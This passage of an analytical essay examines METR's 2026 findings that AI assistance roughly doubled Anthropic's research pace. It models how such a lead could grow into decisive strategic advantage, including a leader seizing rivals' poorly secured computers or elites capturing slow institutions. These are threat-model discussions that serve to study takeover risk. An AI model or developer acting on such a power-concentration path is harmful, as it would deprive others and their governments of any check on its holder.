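Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its own pace, but two documents that METR published on 5 November 2026 cast doubt on whether this was still true. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

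METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on interviews and internal data, including results for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. It also reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with research and found that growth in computing power didn't explain the speed-up. In informal polls, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast.

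METR cautions that the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Claude also still worked mainly as an assistant. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Doubling the pace once doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work, as it did when writing and printing let people build on what others had learned. Anthropic's speed-up could be a single large gain of that kind, which would be consistent with r either below or above 1.

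The effect of automated research on Anthropic's lead depends on when rivals get the same help. Suppose the doubling time falls from four months to two. If a follower gets the speed-up three months after the leader, the leader goes from 1.7 to about 2.8 times ahead. If both get it on the same day, the leader stays 1.7 times ahead, but the lag falls from three months to six weeks. The defender's claim that faster innovation gives challengers more chances holds in the second case, and there is some evidence that this case applies. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI programming had grown a hundredfold in six months, so Anthropic was not the only company using AI to speed up its research.

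The removal of the evidence suggests that spillover may weaken. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that withholding it makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would hand others "a roadmap". He gave both safety and business reasons. Anthropic is keeping its method of improving its research private, as Hanson's imaginary UberTool did.

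Outsiders may also be late to notice such a lead. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who counts only public models can still argue that Anthropic's rate of progress hasn't changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear once the unreleased models are included.

### From a research lead to power over others

Daniel Kokotajlo titled a post *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. A soft takeoff is one without a sudden jump, and the arithmetic shows that his claim is at least possible. At r = 1.2, the acceleration lasts about nine months, which gives everybody plenty of time to see it coming, but the leader is still 55 times ahead after six months.

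Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that small differences in technical skill could open large gaps in power, and ask readers to imagine one company or government with abilities far beyond anyone else's. They also think very fast change might give political elites a burst of power, which those elites could use to take over institutions that adapt too slowly. They list these as possibilities, and their model doesn't estimate how likely either is.

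A 55-fold lead in software research does not by itself give the leader 55 times the power. If the acceleration is narrow, the leader may be extraordinarily good at mathematics and programming but no better than its rivals at running a factory or winning an election. Unfortunately, breaking into computers is like mathematics and programming in that the results are easy to check, because an attack either gets in or doesn't. Yudkowsky's threshold of seizing badly secured machines requires only this narrow skill, and rivals that lost their computers would fall more than three months behind.

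The need for revenue is one of several things that could still leave many parties with competing systems. A laboratory has to sell access to its models to pay for chips, and this lets rivals learn from the models' answers. A leader can avoid this by keeping its best system secret, but only if very patient investors or a government back it.

Followers could also join forces. If capabilities simply added up, five followers together would surpass a leader four times as capable as each of them, but not one 31 times as capable. Capabilities may not add up this way, but a frightening lead would give the other laboratories a strong reason to share methods and results, as Stockfish's volunteers did.

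Power also takes time to build. A leader that has reached its ceiling has about one lag before the others catch up. A three-month lag is long enough for a large attack on computer systems but not for building an army or a chip industry. Governments can also act within three months, if they notice in time. They had already made Anthropic withdraw models in 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first quarter of that year. However, a government that steps in may keep the leading system for itself, which would change who holds the power without dividing it more widely.

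### Who was right in 2010

The critic was right that self-improvement makes AI structurally different from earlier software, and the defender never found a replacement for hiring the leader's engineers. The defender's prediction that people would stay involved for a long time has held up so far, since none of Anthropic's research was fully autonomous in August 2026. But Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled by October with people still involved, so human involvement does not keep competitors level.

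The difference doesn't settle the matter, though the critic treated it as if it did, because the size of the lead depends on r and on the lag. At r = 1.2 and a lag of three months, the leader is 55 times ahead after half a year. If leaks and copying cut the lag to two weeks, the leader is only 2.4 times ahead at the same point. At r = 2, the same cut in the lag reduces the lead after three months from 68 times to about 5. At r = 0.5, the follower nearly catches up within a year even if it copies nothing.

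The record of software leaders losing their lead stops being a guide only if three conditions all hold. First, returns must stay above 1 for many doublings after people leave the research process, which requires enough chips and a distant limit on improvement. Second, rivals must remain months behind even as the time per doubling falls to weeks or days. Third, the leader must be able to act on its advantage before rivals catch up.

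The first of these is undecided. Estimates of r range from 0.5 to 2, and the feedback in 2026 is probably still too weak for acceleration to sustain itself. The second looks more likely than it did in 2010, because the leading laboratories now keep their most important methods secret. Anyone who predicts from the history of Google and Windows that many parties will hold advanced AI is therefore assuming that copying will speed up as quickly as research does.
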